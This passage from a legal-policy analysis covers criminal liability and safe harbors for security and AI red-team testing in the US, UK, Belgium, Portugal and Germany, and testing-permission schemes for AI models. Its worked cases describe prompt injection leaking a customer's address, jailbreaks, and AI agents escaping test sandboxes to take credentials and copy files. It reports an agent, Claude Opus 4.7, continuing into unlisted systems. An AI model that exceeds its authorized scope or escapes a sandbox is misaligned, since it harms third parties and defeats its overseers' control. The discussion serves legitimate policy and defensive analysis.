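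In case 2, the restriction on charging people for breaking terms of service helps the researcher little. The Justice Department says prosecutors may charge someone for entering another person's account on a shared service, and viewing the stranger's order is close to that. The researcher would have to rely on the good-faith definition, which fits well if they were looking for a security flaw, stopped once they saw a stranger's address and reported the flaw. A safe harbor from the shop would cover its assistant but would not bind the model's supplier or the database host, and the stranger could still complain to a privacy regulator.

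The company in Case 3 cannot easily call the break-in good-faith research, because it was measuring its model's abilities, not trying to make the outsider's systems safer, and the agent's methods were not designed to avoid harming the outsider. The policy's rule that prosecutors need a defendant who knew the facts that made the access unauthorized protects the company better. The December 2026 guidance supports this protection too, but it also treats wilful blindness as important, so a company that ignored repeated escapes could not rely on it. The outsider's disclosure policy would rarely help, since even a generous one is unlikely to cover an agent that takes credentials and copies private files.

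The researcher in case 4 aims to find and report security flaws, a purpose that fits the Justice Department's definition exactly. The requirement to avoid harm is harder to meet. An agent that can choose its own methods needs technical limits on how fast it sends requests and whether it may try passwords, because an instruction in its prompt is weak evidence of careful design. Prosecutors would also consider how sensitive hospital systems are. Each company promise covers only the hospital that makes it. If 60 of 300 hospitals publish a policy that allows such testing, the researcher has permission from those 60 and should leave out the other 240, or at least keep the agent to their public pages. The AI developer could still close the researcher's account.

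Promises protect the team least in case 5. The Justice Department's definition concerns access to computers, whereas this test measures whether people believe a message, and the department's policy does not limit fraud charges. CISA lists social engineering (manipulating people) among the activities that companies may want to prohibit, so a typical disclosure policy may exclude phishing. The AI developer could promise not to sue over the messages its model wrote, but it cannot waive claims that the office workers or the bank might have against the team.

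## Defences written into statute

A court must apply a statutory defence, whatever the prosecutor thinks of the case. A researcher who meets its conditions is entitled to an acquittal, and a new Attorney General cannot withdraw that protection by changing enforcement policy. In England, such a defence would also defeat a private prosecution brought by a company.

A defence often helps only late in a case. Police can still arrest a researcher and seize their computers while they check whether its conditions were met. A defence also covers only the offences it names, so one limited to section 1 of the CMA, the basic access offence, would not help someone charged under section 3 with impairing a server.

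### Who has to prove what

The prosecution must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, but a defence in an English statute can place one of two burdens on the defendant. Under the Terrorism Act, a defendant who claims a reasonable excuse for keeping bomb instructions only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act requires the defendant "to prove" the defence, normally by showing that it is more likely true than not.

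Suppose a researcher with thin notes says she meant to report a flaw, and the jury thinks her account is possible but probably untrue. The jury should acquit her under the Terrorism Act model but convict her under the Data Protection Act model. British ministers have not said publicly which model they prefer for the CMA.

Legislators can also write the exception into the offence, so that good-faith research does not count as unauthorized. The prosecution then has to prove that the exception does not apply. Belgian and Portuguese courts reach a similar result by giving defendants the benefit of a reasonable doubt about whether their act was justified, as well as about whether they committed it.

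### Attempts to amend the Computer Misuse Act

The CyberUp Campaign, a British industry group, wants judges to weigh four things: whether an act's likely benefit outweighed its likely harm, whether the person took reasonable steps to limit the risk, whether they acted in good faith, and whether they were competent to do the work. The first three resemble the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research, which does not include competence.

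Parliament has considered several versions of a defence to the Computer Misuse Act. Lord Arbuthnot's, recorded in Hansard's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022), relied partly on whether the owner would have consented to the test if they had known its circumstances and the reasons for it. It also covered tests necessary to detect crime. The Record reports that Labour proposed a public-interest defence while in opposition. In government, Labour's science minister, Patrick Vallance, opposed data bill amendments that would have created a defence, according to Computing's *Government rejects latest bid to reform UK’s outdated Computer Misuse Act*. Their sponsor, Lord Holmes, withdrew them in January 2025.

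Lord Clement-Jones tried again with an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which the Lords debated on 4 March 2026. It would have protected people charged under section 1 or section 3 if their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or "justified as being in the public interest". Baroness Coffey accepted the crime-prevention ground but objected to the public-interest one, which she thought people used to justify too many things (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

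The ground she rejected matters more for AI red teaming. A researcher who tests whether a hiring chatbot discriminates against women may uncover a breach of equality law, but in Britain this is normally a civil wrong, not a crime. Someone testing whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice would have the same difficulty. With only the crime-prevention ground, the amendment would have protected many searches for security flaws but few for other harmful behaviour.

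### From a pledge to a missing bill

Security minister Dan Jarvis said in December 2025 that the government was "looking at a legal change" to create a statutory defence for researchers who met "certain safeguards", according to Computer Weekly. Lord Katz, the government's whip in the Lords, went further in the March debate, saying ministers intended to legislate once they had finished the work and Parliament had time. He described a limited defence to section 1 for "trusted" researchers. Hansard records that officials had by then briefed more than 100 industry and expert stakeholders, including the owners of computer systems. Lord Clement-Jones withdrew his amendment.

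The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, put reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a National Security Bill. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* reports that the briefing notes promise to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". The notes do not set out the terms of a defence. They also refer to Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which could restrict people whom the authorities consider a continuing threat.

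The National Security (State Threats) Bill has caused some confusion because its name is similar to that of the National Security Bill. Ministers introduced the State Threats Bill on 9 June, and it became law on 8 July, according to the government factsheet page *National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026). Its long title, published by UK Parliament, concerns organizations involved in threats from foreign powers and does not mention computer misuse. In late July, after that Act had passed, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* still described the National Security Bill as "forthcoming". The only detailed account of the defence therefore comes from people briefed by officials, and ministers could change the defence before Parliament sees a text.

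### What officials have reportedly proposed

*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, Alexander Martin's report for The Record, describes a proposed defence based on what sources told him. The defence would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to do the testing themselves, not direct someone else to do it, and stop as soon as they found a flaw. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, which grants chartered status to security professionals, would qualify. Officials reportedly put the number of accredited people at about 300, or 0.4% of a workforce of nearly 70,000.

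Because the defence would cover only scanning, it would mostly protect work that carries little legal risk. Commercial services such as Shodan already scan the internet continuously from outside Britain, and a website owner normally consents to ordinary requests for public pages. The defence would be more useful for requests like the one that led to Daniel Cuthbert's conviction, if a court counted them as scanning.

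Critics told The Record that the duty to stop would make many reports nearly worthless. Owners routinely ask for proof before they act on a report. Scanners often infer a flaw from a version number, which may not show whether the owner has already fixed it, so a researcher who could not check would have to report a flaw without confirming it.

Critics called the accreditation rule "pay to play". Bug bounty hunters, academics and hobbyists find many flaws, but few of these researchers would qualify. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, said that such a rule would "criminalise the individual, not the act". If two people sent identical requests to the same server, only the one without chartered status would be committing a crime. CyberUp's principles include competence, but a judge could accept a long record of careful work as evidence of it.

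Some of the people briefed suspected that officials mainly wanted to solve the government's own legal problems. They said officials had acknowledged in meetings that the Act constrains the police and the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre told The Record its activities comply with the law but would not say how many of its staff are chartered.

### Why ministers want a narrow defence

The government fears that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Jarvis said that reform must not undermine "law enforcement's ability to take action against cyber criminals" and must include strong safeguards against misuse.

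There is a good argument against making good intentions a defence to section 1. Investigators sometimes catch an intruder before the intruder has stolen or damaged anything, and section 1 may then be the only charge available. At that stage a thief and a researcher can look much the same, since both use the same tools and have got past a login. With such a defence, a thief could easily claim good intentions, and on the Terrorism Act model the prosecution would have to disprove the claim.

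Each of the reported restrictions addresses part of that worry. The police can check an accreditation in minutes, and the council can presumably withdraw it from someone who abuses it. Stopping at the first sign of a flaw protects the people whose records it could expose. System owners benefit too, because a hospital that detects an intruder has to treat them as hostile, even if they apologise the next day.

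Lord Fuller, a Conservative peer, called the March amendment "a hackers' charter". He argued that its supporters had in mind a teenager at a keyboard, but that AI could now automate attacks on an industrial scale and its users could claim the same defence. He also complained that a hacker who found something would go free while one who found nothing would be guilty.

These arguments justify conditions on what a researcher may do, but their support for the accreditation rule is much weaker. A criminal posing as a researcher would find it hard to report every flaw to a government agency within a day, because the report would name them and get the flaw fixed. A prompt reporting requirement therefore separates honest people from criminals more directly than a professional title does, and it also lets honest amateurs use the defence.

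Industry groups told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals. This is weak evidence because most of those countries rely on prosecutors' discretion rather than a defence that judges must apply, Germany's reform is still a proposal, and Belgium's rules date only from 2023.

### Belgium's deadlines

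In its April 2026 report (described in SecurityBrief UK's *Campaign urges UK cyber law reform to back researchers*, 2026), CyberUp argues that Britain has fallen behind other countries. Belgium offers the clearest contrast. The first version of its statutory defence took effect in February 2023, and the rules are now in articles 22 and 23 of its cybersecurity law of 26 April 2024.

Any person or company may report a possible flaw to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority. Those who do so do not commit certain offences, including unauthorized access, data interference and interception, if they meet the law's conditions. They must have had no intent to defraud or harm, and must have done only what was necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw. They must send a short report to the centre and the system's owner within 24 hours of discovery, and a full one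 within 72 hours. They may not publish details of the flaw without the centre's consent.

Belgian researchers can check that a flaw is real before reporting it because the law covers steps to "verify" it, which avoids the British plan's worst problem. But they give up control over publication. If they think the owner and the centre are both moving too slowly, they cannot warn the public and be sure of keeping the protection.

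Lord Fuller's complaint about results has some merit when applied to the Belgian exemption, which is for people who report flaws. Someone who gets past a login and finds nothing wrong beyond it has little to report, though a sensible judge would probably treat the way past the login as the flaw. But a researcher who tried 20 passwords without success may have committed an attempted offence, and it is unclear what they could report.

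### Portugal's list of forbidden techniques

Portugal added article 8-A to its cybercrime law through Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025. The article exempts acts that would otherwise count as unauthorized access or interception, if the person's only aim is to find flaws they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. The person may not seek financial gain beyond normal professional pay. This condition excludes extortion but leaves some doubt about whether a hobbyist who hopes for a bounty is protected.

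The researcher must immediately tell the owner, any organization responsible for affected personal data, and the national cybersecurity centre. The researcher must also keep what they obtained confidential and delete it within ten days after the owner fixes the flaw. The article forbids techniques including phishing and other social engineering, stealing passwords, installing malware, and flooding a server with traffic.

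A list like this is easier to follow than a general duty of proportionality, and easier to write into an AI agent's controls. However, the Portuguese rule is stricter about accidents. The researcher's acts must not disrupt the service or damage data, so a careful tester could lose the exemption because of an unexpected crash. A Belgian court would ask whether the test was proportionate, so a tester who caused a crash by accident would have a better chance of staying protected.

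### Germany's unfinished reform

Germany's Justice Ministry published a draft law in November 2024, days before the governing coalition collapsed. It would not have treated access as "unauthorized" if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to the system's operator, the software's maker or the federal cybersecurity agency, and if the access was necessary to find the flaw. The same exception would have applied to intercepting and altering data. The draft set no reporting deadline and did not require accreditation.

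A case from the same year shows a gap in that wording. A court in Jülich fined a freelance programmer €3,000 after he used a password that a company had left readable in its software and opened a database of other businesses' customers. He had been investigating a technical problem for a client, not looking for flaws. The draft would have protected someone who set out to find a flaw, but someone who came across one while doing something else would have had to argue about exactly when their purpose changed.

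Germany's new coalition agreed in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty while preventing abuse. In August 2026, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German Informatics Society, still recommended changes to the law. It deals separately with trade secrets and copyright, under which a researcher could face a civil claim even after an acquittal.

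### American bills

Washington State has had a statutory exception since 2016. Its computer crime law excludes "white hat security research" from the definition of access "without authorization", and defines such research in much the same words the US Justice Department later adopted for its charging policy. Because the exception is part of the definition of the offence, the prosecution must prove that it does not apply. But the exception covers only charges under Washington law, so someone it protects could still face a federal charge for the same act.

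Congress has considered narrower changes. Aaron's Law, proposed in 2013 and named after Aaron Swartz, would have stopped prosecutors from using the CFAA against people who merely broke terms of service. Congress did not pass it, but *Van Buren* later achieved part of the same aim. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, proposed in 2021 and also not passed, would have protected some researchers who used automated tools to collect social media data, if they followed privacy rules. It came closer to covering AI auditing than any hacking defence has, because it did not require researchers to be looking for a security flaw.

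The state AI bills reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* do not fill the gap.

### The four schemes compared

| Question | UK plan, as reported | Belgium | Portugal | German draft of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | British nationals with chartered accreditation | Any person or company | Anyone who aims only to find flaws and improve security, and seeks no gain beyond normal pay | Anyone who intends to find a flaw and report it |
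| Acts covered | Scanning internet-facing systems | Unauthorized access, interference with data, interception and some related offences | Unauthorized access and interception | Unauthorized access, interception and altering data |
| Proportionality | Stop on identifying a flaw | Only what is necessary and proportionate to verify and report the flaw | Only what is necessary, with no disruption, damage or forbidden techniques | Only what is necessary to find the flaw |
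| Reporting | Responsible reporting, with no known deadline | Short report in 24 hours and full report in 72, to the owner and national centre | Immediate report to the owner, any data controller and the national centre | Intent to report, with no deadline |
| Civil claims | No known protection | No general protection, though people who report flaws they learned of at work are not liable for passing on the necessary information | No general protection | No general protection |

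The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, encourages member states to consider exempting researchers from civil liability as well as prosecution. None of these schemes provides a general exemption from civil liability. An acquittal or exemption from prosecution can still help in a civil case if the system owner's claim depends on showing that the researcher committed a crime, but it does not protect the researcher from a claim for breach of contract.

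### Tests run by AI agents

The British plan's requirement that researchers test personally is hard to apply to software. Researchers can't scan thousands of servers by hand, so "personally" must allow some automation. An ordinary scanner sends requests that its user chose in advance. An AI agent reads each reply and decides what to try next, as a junior colleague would, and the plan reportedly forbids delegating the work to colleagues. The Record found that the proposals had not addressed whether using an agent meets the requirement. An industry commentator quoted by Computer Weekly lists "agentic red-teaming" among the activities that leave British researchers at criminal risk.

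A workable rule would treat the agent as a tool and make the defence depend on what its user did to control it. Belgian and Portuguese law already allow that reading, because neither requires the person to carry out every step by hand. Companies, which always act through someone or something else, can also use the Belgian procedure.

Using an agent makes the conditions harder to meet. If a researcher tells an agent to confirm a flaw by reading one record and the agent copies 10,000, a Belgian judge would have to decide whether the researcher went beyond what was necessary. The researcher would have a fair argument only if they had set a technical limit that unexpectedly failed.

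Belgian law does not specify whether the 24-hour deadline runs from an agent's discovery of a flaw. An agent may log a flaw at midnight, and its user may not read the log until the next afternoon. The safe course is to count from the log entry and have the agent alert someone at once.

### Security flaws and safety flaws

All four schemes use computer security terms. Under the NIS2 directive, which the Belgian and Portuguese laws implement, a vulnerability is a weakness in a digital product or service that a "cyber threat" can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly, as something that could damage or adversely affect systems, their users "and other persons".

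That definition covers a prompt injection that leaks customers' orders. It may also cover a jailbreak that gets working malware out of a chatbot, because the attacker exploits a weakness in the service and harms other people. Like the Justice Department's definition, it fits a biased hiring tool poorly, so a researcher who broke into the tool's database to prove the bias could not count on either definition for protection.

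The German draft refers to a weakness or "another security risk". The German word, *Sicherheit*, means both safety and security, so a defendant could argue that the exception covers dangerous medical advice. But a court would probably take the narrower view, because the draft was a reform of computer crime law and defined the risk as a *Sicherheitslücke*, which ordinarily means a security hole.

The British plan is even narrower. Ellis understands it to cover only scanning for known vulnerabilities, which would not show how a model answers a question. Of the British proposals, only a public-interest defence would clearly have covered safety research, and a judge would still have had to decide that the particular test was justified.

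### Cases 1, 2 and 4

The reported British plan would not protect the researcher in case 1, who jailbreaks a chatbot, because typing prompts is not scanning and few AI researchers are chartered security professionals. In Britain, these researchers still have to rely on the argument that the developer had consented to ordinary use of the account.

The same researcher would seldom need a defence in Belgium, where exceeding the access one was given has long been a crime only if the person intended to defraud or harm. Portugal's access offence depends more on the owner's permission, so article 8-A matters more there. It could protect a researcher whose jailbreak exposes a security weakness and who reports it immediately. A jailbreak that produces only an offensive joke probably falls outside the article, though prosecutors are also least likely to bring that sort of case.

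In case 2, the researcher plants a hidden instruction and a shop's AI assistant reveals a stranger's address. The British plan would not cover this either, even for a chartered professional, because the researcher exploited a flaw rather than only scanning for one.

Belgian law could protect the researcher if they stopped at the first address and reported it in time, but their actions must also have been "necessary". A prosecutor could argue that obtaining a stranger's data was unnecessary because a test between two of the researcher's own accounts would have proved the flaw. The researcher's best answer is that they did not expect the instruction to work, or had no way of opening a second account.

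Portugal also requires that the research not break data protection law, so the criminal defence could depend on whether the researcher had a lawful reason to handle the address. A prosecutor might also call the hidden instruction social engineering, which article 8-A forbids. Prompt injection is described that way, but the ban makes most sense as a protection for people, and here the researcher deceived a program.

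Case 4 comes closest to what the British plan covers, since the agent begins by scanning hospitals' public websites. For the defence to apply, the researcher would have to be one of the roughly 300 accredited people, a court would have to accept that a person using an agent is testing personally, and the agent would have to stop when it identified a flaw. It is unclear whether the agent could then move on to the next hospital. The defence would no longer apply if the agent tried a factory-set password, and it would not cover a section 3 charge over a crashed server.

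A Belgian researcher could let the agent confirm each flaw, within limits, without needing accreditation. Reporting might become the main constraint. If the agent found flaws at 40 hospitals overnight, the researcher would owe each hospital and the national centre a short report within a day and a full report within three days. A researcher who could not write that many reports should test fewer hospitals at a time.

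Portugal's defence would not cover an agent that stole passwords or flooded a server, so the researcher would want to block those techniques in software. It is less clear whether the agent could try a factory-set password that the manufacturer has published, because the researcher has not stolen it. A crash that interrupted a hospital's service could end the protection even if nobody foresaw it. The defence covers only access and interception, so it would not protect the researcher against a separate charge of damaging the system.

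None of these defences applies outside the country that enacted it. A researcher in Brussels who follows the Belgian procedure could still commit an offence under British or American law if the list includes hospitals in Leeds or Texas.

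## Permission granted before a test

If a computer's owner approves a test in advance, access within the limits of that approval is authorized under both the CFAA and the CMA. The tester needs no defence and does not have to persuade a prosecutor of their good faith. The approval does not protect access beyond those limits, so its wording usually matters more than the tester's motives.

### The penetration-testing agreement

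Security firms have relied on advance permission for decades. Before a penetration test, in which hired testers attack a client's systems to find weaknesses, the two sides sign an agreement recording the client's consent. It normally lists the targets by internet address or domain name, and anything not listed is off limits. The rules of engagement set out how the testers may work. They might allow testing only at night, forbid attempts to crash a server, and let testers open one customer's record to prove a flaw but not copy the whole database.

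Most clients rent some of their computers, and they cannot consent on the hosting company's behalf. The big cloud companies publish standing rules that generally let customers test their own rented servers but not flood them with traffic or attack shared equipment. Smaller hosts may want a written request. The two Coalfire testers arrested in an Iowa courthouse had a letter from the state but not from the county that owned the building. A careful tester therefore asks who controls each target and gets a separate letter from every owner.

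The agreement also lists events that stop the test, such as a failing service, signs of a real intruder, or contact with an unlisted machine. Each side names someone the other can reach at any hour.

### What to add when the tester is an AI agent

A human tester who reaches an unlisted address can stop and phone the client. An agent may not notice, or may notice and continue, as Claude Opus 4.7 did inside a real company's systems. The network should therefore enforce the agreed list of targets by blocking connections to every other address. Before the agent starts, someone should also try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. That check might have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The agreement should name one party responsible for the check, because otherwise each may assume that the other has done it.

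Passwords need a separate rule because a password found on one of the client's servers might also open an account at another company. Human testers often use passwords they find to get further into the client's network. An agent should not be able to use any login details it finds until a person has confirmed that they are for a listed system.

The agent's instructions can also undermine the agreement. If the prompt says that everything the agent can reach is a simulation, the agent has a reason to dismiss evidence that a target is real. Evaluators may want such a prompt so that the agent does not refuse to attack, but then they cannot rely on its judgment to keep it within scope.

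Any contact with an unlisted machine should end the run automatically. The logs should be kept where the agent cannot alter them. The agreement should also specify who will notify the machine's owner, how quickly, and what will happen to any copied data.

The agreement granting permission can include an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. The indemnity determines which side pays, but a third party can still sue either one, and an indemnity cannot protect anyone from prison.

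### Public schemes compared

Governments have set up or proposed several schemes for testing with permission. Some schemes themselves give the tester legal protection, while others only provide access to the system.

| Scheme | Who gives permission | Who tests | What they test | Legal protection for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK illegal-image testing | A government minister | Organizations the minister authorizes | Whether technology can create illegal sexual images | Defences to listed image offences, once regulations provide them |
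| EU threat-led testing | The financial firm and its suppliers | Qualified outside or in-house testers | Security of live financial systems | Consent only |
| EU AI Act evaluations | The developer, which the Commission can fine for refusing | The Commission or experts it appoints | General-purpose AI models | Consent only |
| UK and US government institutes | The developer, by agreement | Government staff and their contractors | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Mainly consent, plus the usual rules for officials |
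| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Outsiders working inside the company | The developer's models and safety practices | Consent, plus whatever the contract adds |
| Obernolte-Trahan audit bill | The developer, under a legal duty | Auditors with a government licence | The largest developers' control of catastrophic risks | Consent, plus immunity from some civil claims |

### Authorized testing for illegal images

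British developers have had no safe way to test whether their models will produce sexual images of children, because making such an image is an offence even for research. As a result, images could be removed only after someone had created and shared them, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

Under sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State may authorize people to test whether technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. Regulations may then give those people defences to a list of offences. The scheme combines two kinds of safe harbor, prior permission and a statutory defence, because only people with permission can use the defence.

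According to a memorandum published by UK Parliament, the bill already contained a narrower power to authorize tests of tools for generating child abuse images. Ministers replaced it in November 2025. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the new version would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The final list of offences includes making and possessing indecent images of children, sharing intimate images of adults, and a new offence of making, adapting or possessing a child abuse image generator. Without authorization, a red team that retrains a model to test how easily its safeguards can be removed could commit that last offence, which carries up to five years in prison.

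PublicTechnology expected the authorized bodies to include AI developers and child protection organizations such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The regulations may impose conditions and fees, and may make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine. A large developer will manage the fees and approval procedures more easily than an academic will.

The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but a tester is protected only once regulations have created the defences and the minister has issued an authorization. Until then, someone who starts testing because the Act has passed is still committing an offence.

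The list for England and Wales includes no CMA offences. An authorized charity could generate illegal images with a model running on its own machines, but it would still need the developer's consent to bypass security on the developer's servers. If its agent escaped and entered another company's network, the minister's authorization would not be a defence to a hacking charge.

### Live tests of European banks

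The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires firms that regulators select to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The testers study which criminals or hostile states are likely to target the firm and then imitate their methods. They attack the live systems that customers use, and the attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, so everyone else responds as they would to a real attack.

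The firm decides which important functions the test should cover, and the regulator must approve that scope. If the test will reach an outside technology supplier, the firm must arrange for the supplier to take part. If the test might harm the supplier's other customers, the supplier can instead agree to a joint test for several financial firms. Testers need suitable qualifications and insurance that covers negligence and misconduct. The largest banks must use outside testers, while other firms can sometimes use their own staff.

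The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to commission test attacks on their own systems. These attacks are lawful because the firm and its suppliers have consented. After the test, the regulator certifies that it met the rules so that regulators elsewhere in the EU can accept it, but the certificate does not grant immunity.

DORA is a useful model for testing AI agents outside a sandbox because it shows that a regulator can allow weeks of realistic hacking on systems people depend on, provided that every owner has agreed and someone can stop the test. However, it depends on knowing in advance whose computers the testers will reach, and an agent that escapes can reach computers no one planned for.

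### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model. It may do so to investigate serious risks across the EU, or to check compliance with the Act when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic had so far relied on requests for information.

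A developer that refuses access risks a fine, but Article 92 does not entitle the experts to break in. If the developer complies, the access is authorized and the experts need no special defence for using it as agreed. They get no general immunity, and that authorization does not cover testing the developer's cloud provider or customers.

The developer does not choose these experts, which is the scheme's main advantage over an ordinary testing contract. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office to go further and accredit a network of outside evaluators. It argues that oversight of their competence and independence would make developers more willing to share sensitive information. Accreditation would help an evaluator get access, but it would not by itself change what hacking law allows.

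### The government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as part of a government department, and Parliament has not given it a statutory power to demand models. It tests them by agreement with developers. In October 2026 it was evaluating the latest models after working with leading developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Without a statutory power, it cannot rely on section 10 of the CMA, so it needs the developer's consent like anyone else.

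Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models with their developers' consent. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 under an earlier name.

Executive Order 14409 also calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of the framework describes a licensing system in practice, because the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models.

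The pressure on developers makes little difference to the testers' position under hacking law, though it may matter a great deal politically, because a developer that reluctantly hands over a model has still authorized the government to use it. But an executive order cannot create an exception to the CFAA, so officials who released an agent onto an outsider's network could not cite the framework as permission.

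### Evaluators inside the company

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development. An earlier essay had called for embedded evaluators to have "employee-like access". Anthropic voluntarily committed to this and has begun working with some such evaluators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the legislative proposals met a chilly reception outside the company.

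Employee-like access would let an evaluator examine systems that outsiders never see, and the developer's consent would make that lawful. However, the evaluator would not automatically get an employee's protections. California requires employers to cover losses their employees incur at work, but that rule would not normally apply to someone on another organization's payroll, so the contract would need to promise the same coverage. The contract should also specify what the evaluator may publish and whether the developer can end the arrangement after a critical finding.

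An embedded evaluator who watches tests as they happen could change the legal position in case 3. Once the evaluator reports that an agent is inside a third party's network, the company can no longer use its usual defence that it didn't know. The evaluator therefore needs a direct line to someone who can stop the test.

### The Obernolte-Trahan audit bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. One co-sponsor cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

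The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization", or IVO. The requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An IVO would assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally, and report at least every six months. The developer would have to give the IVO access to systems, staff and unredacted records, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend work on the model.

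Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft of the bill would have written CAISI into statute and had it certify the auditors. The bill as introduced makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for licensing.

Unlike most access schemes, the bill would also protect the tester. A licensed IVO would be immune from civil claims for losses resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

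The immunity is much better suited to an auditor who misses a danger than to one whose own test does damage. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an IVO's agent escaped and a hospital spent $60,000 on the clean-up, the loss would be far below that threshold, and the hospital could probably still sue. If the same escape caused over $1 billion in property damage, the IVO might be immune. The immunity covers claims for loss but not criminal charges, and nothing in the auditing section authorizes an IVO to enter a third party's computer.

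Other certification plans would protect the company being tested. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a proposal, backed by the nonprofit Fathom, to give companies some legal immunity if they prove they meet safety standards. Such a plan would give developers a reason to invite testers in, but it would weaken the legal claims of people harmed by a certified model.

The Illinois legislature passed a bill whose distinguishing feature is independent audits (IAPP, *A view from DC*). The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models. The House version has no such provision, and negotiators have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit duties of this kind (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section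 Summary*, 2026).

### Who chooses the tester

The best argument for prior permission is that it prevents harm as well as settling liability. A hospital that knows about a test can back up its data, exclude medical equipment from the test and have engineers ready. A statutory defence is available only after the test, when a careless tester may already have interrupted someone's treatment. Permission also keeps the owner from treating a well-meaning tester as a criminal.

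An owner can refuse permission for a test, and the owners with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor for outside evaluators, according to Stanford HAI. Many of the signatories would gain little from a scheme that admits only a few approved firms.

Developers can also shape the tests they allow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes developers choosing the timing and depth of outside assessments according to what they expect to be most informative. This is reasonable for a company trying to improve its product, but it also lets the company avoid an awkward test without openly forbidding it. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law on advanced AI, argues that conflict-of-interest rules do not solve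 the problem if developers still choose their own assessors. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by having the government license auditors and letting it order extra assessments, but developers would still choose and hire their auditors from the licensed firms.

Having the government assign the auditor would reduce the developer's influence, but it would give officials more power to exclude critics or ignore unwelcome subjects. Licensing may also make weak tests seem authoritative. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete, but officials would first have to recognize that the methods were obsolete.

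Prior permission should be required for tests that could hurt other people while they run, such as live hacking or generating illegal images. It is a poor requirement for ordinary tests of a public chatbot, where the tester uses only their own account and the developer may not want to hear the result. The FRONTIER Act's licences would not settle whether these ordinary tests need permission. An unlicensed researcher could still test a chatbot, with the same legal risks as before.

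### Cases 3 and 4

A developer's permission cannot cover the outsider's computers in case 3. Authorization has to come from someone entitled to control access to the particular machine, and owning the agent that broke into it does not give the developer that right. Neither a contract with the developer nor a licence to audit the developer gives an evaluator that right.

Legislators could authorize such access directly, since both hacking statutes allow for official powers. None of the schemes above does so for an escaped agent. A law that did would make people who had never heard of the tests bear their risk, for the benefit of the company running them.

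Permission within the test still matters as evidence. A signed list of targets, backed by a network block, shows that the company did not intend the agent to go beyond them. An outside evaluator with the client's written assurance that the machines were offline can plausibly deny knowing that its agent was attacking third parties' systems. The assurance no longer supports that denial once someone sees the agent reach the internet. The same agreement could hurt the evaluator in a negligence suit if it required a connection check that nobody carried out.

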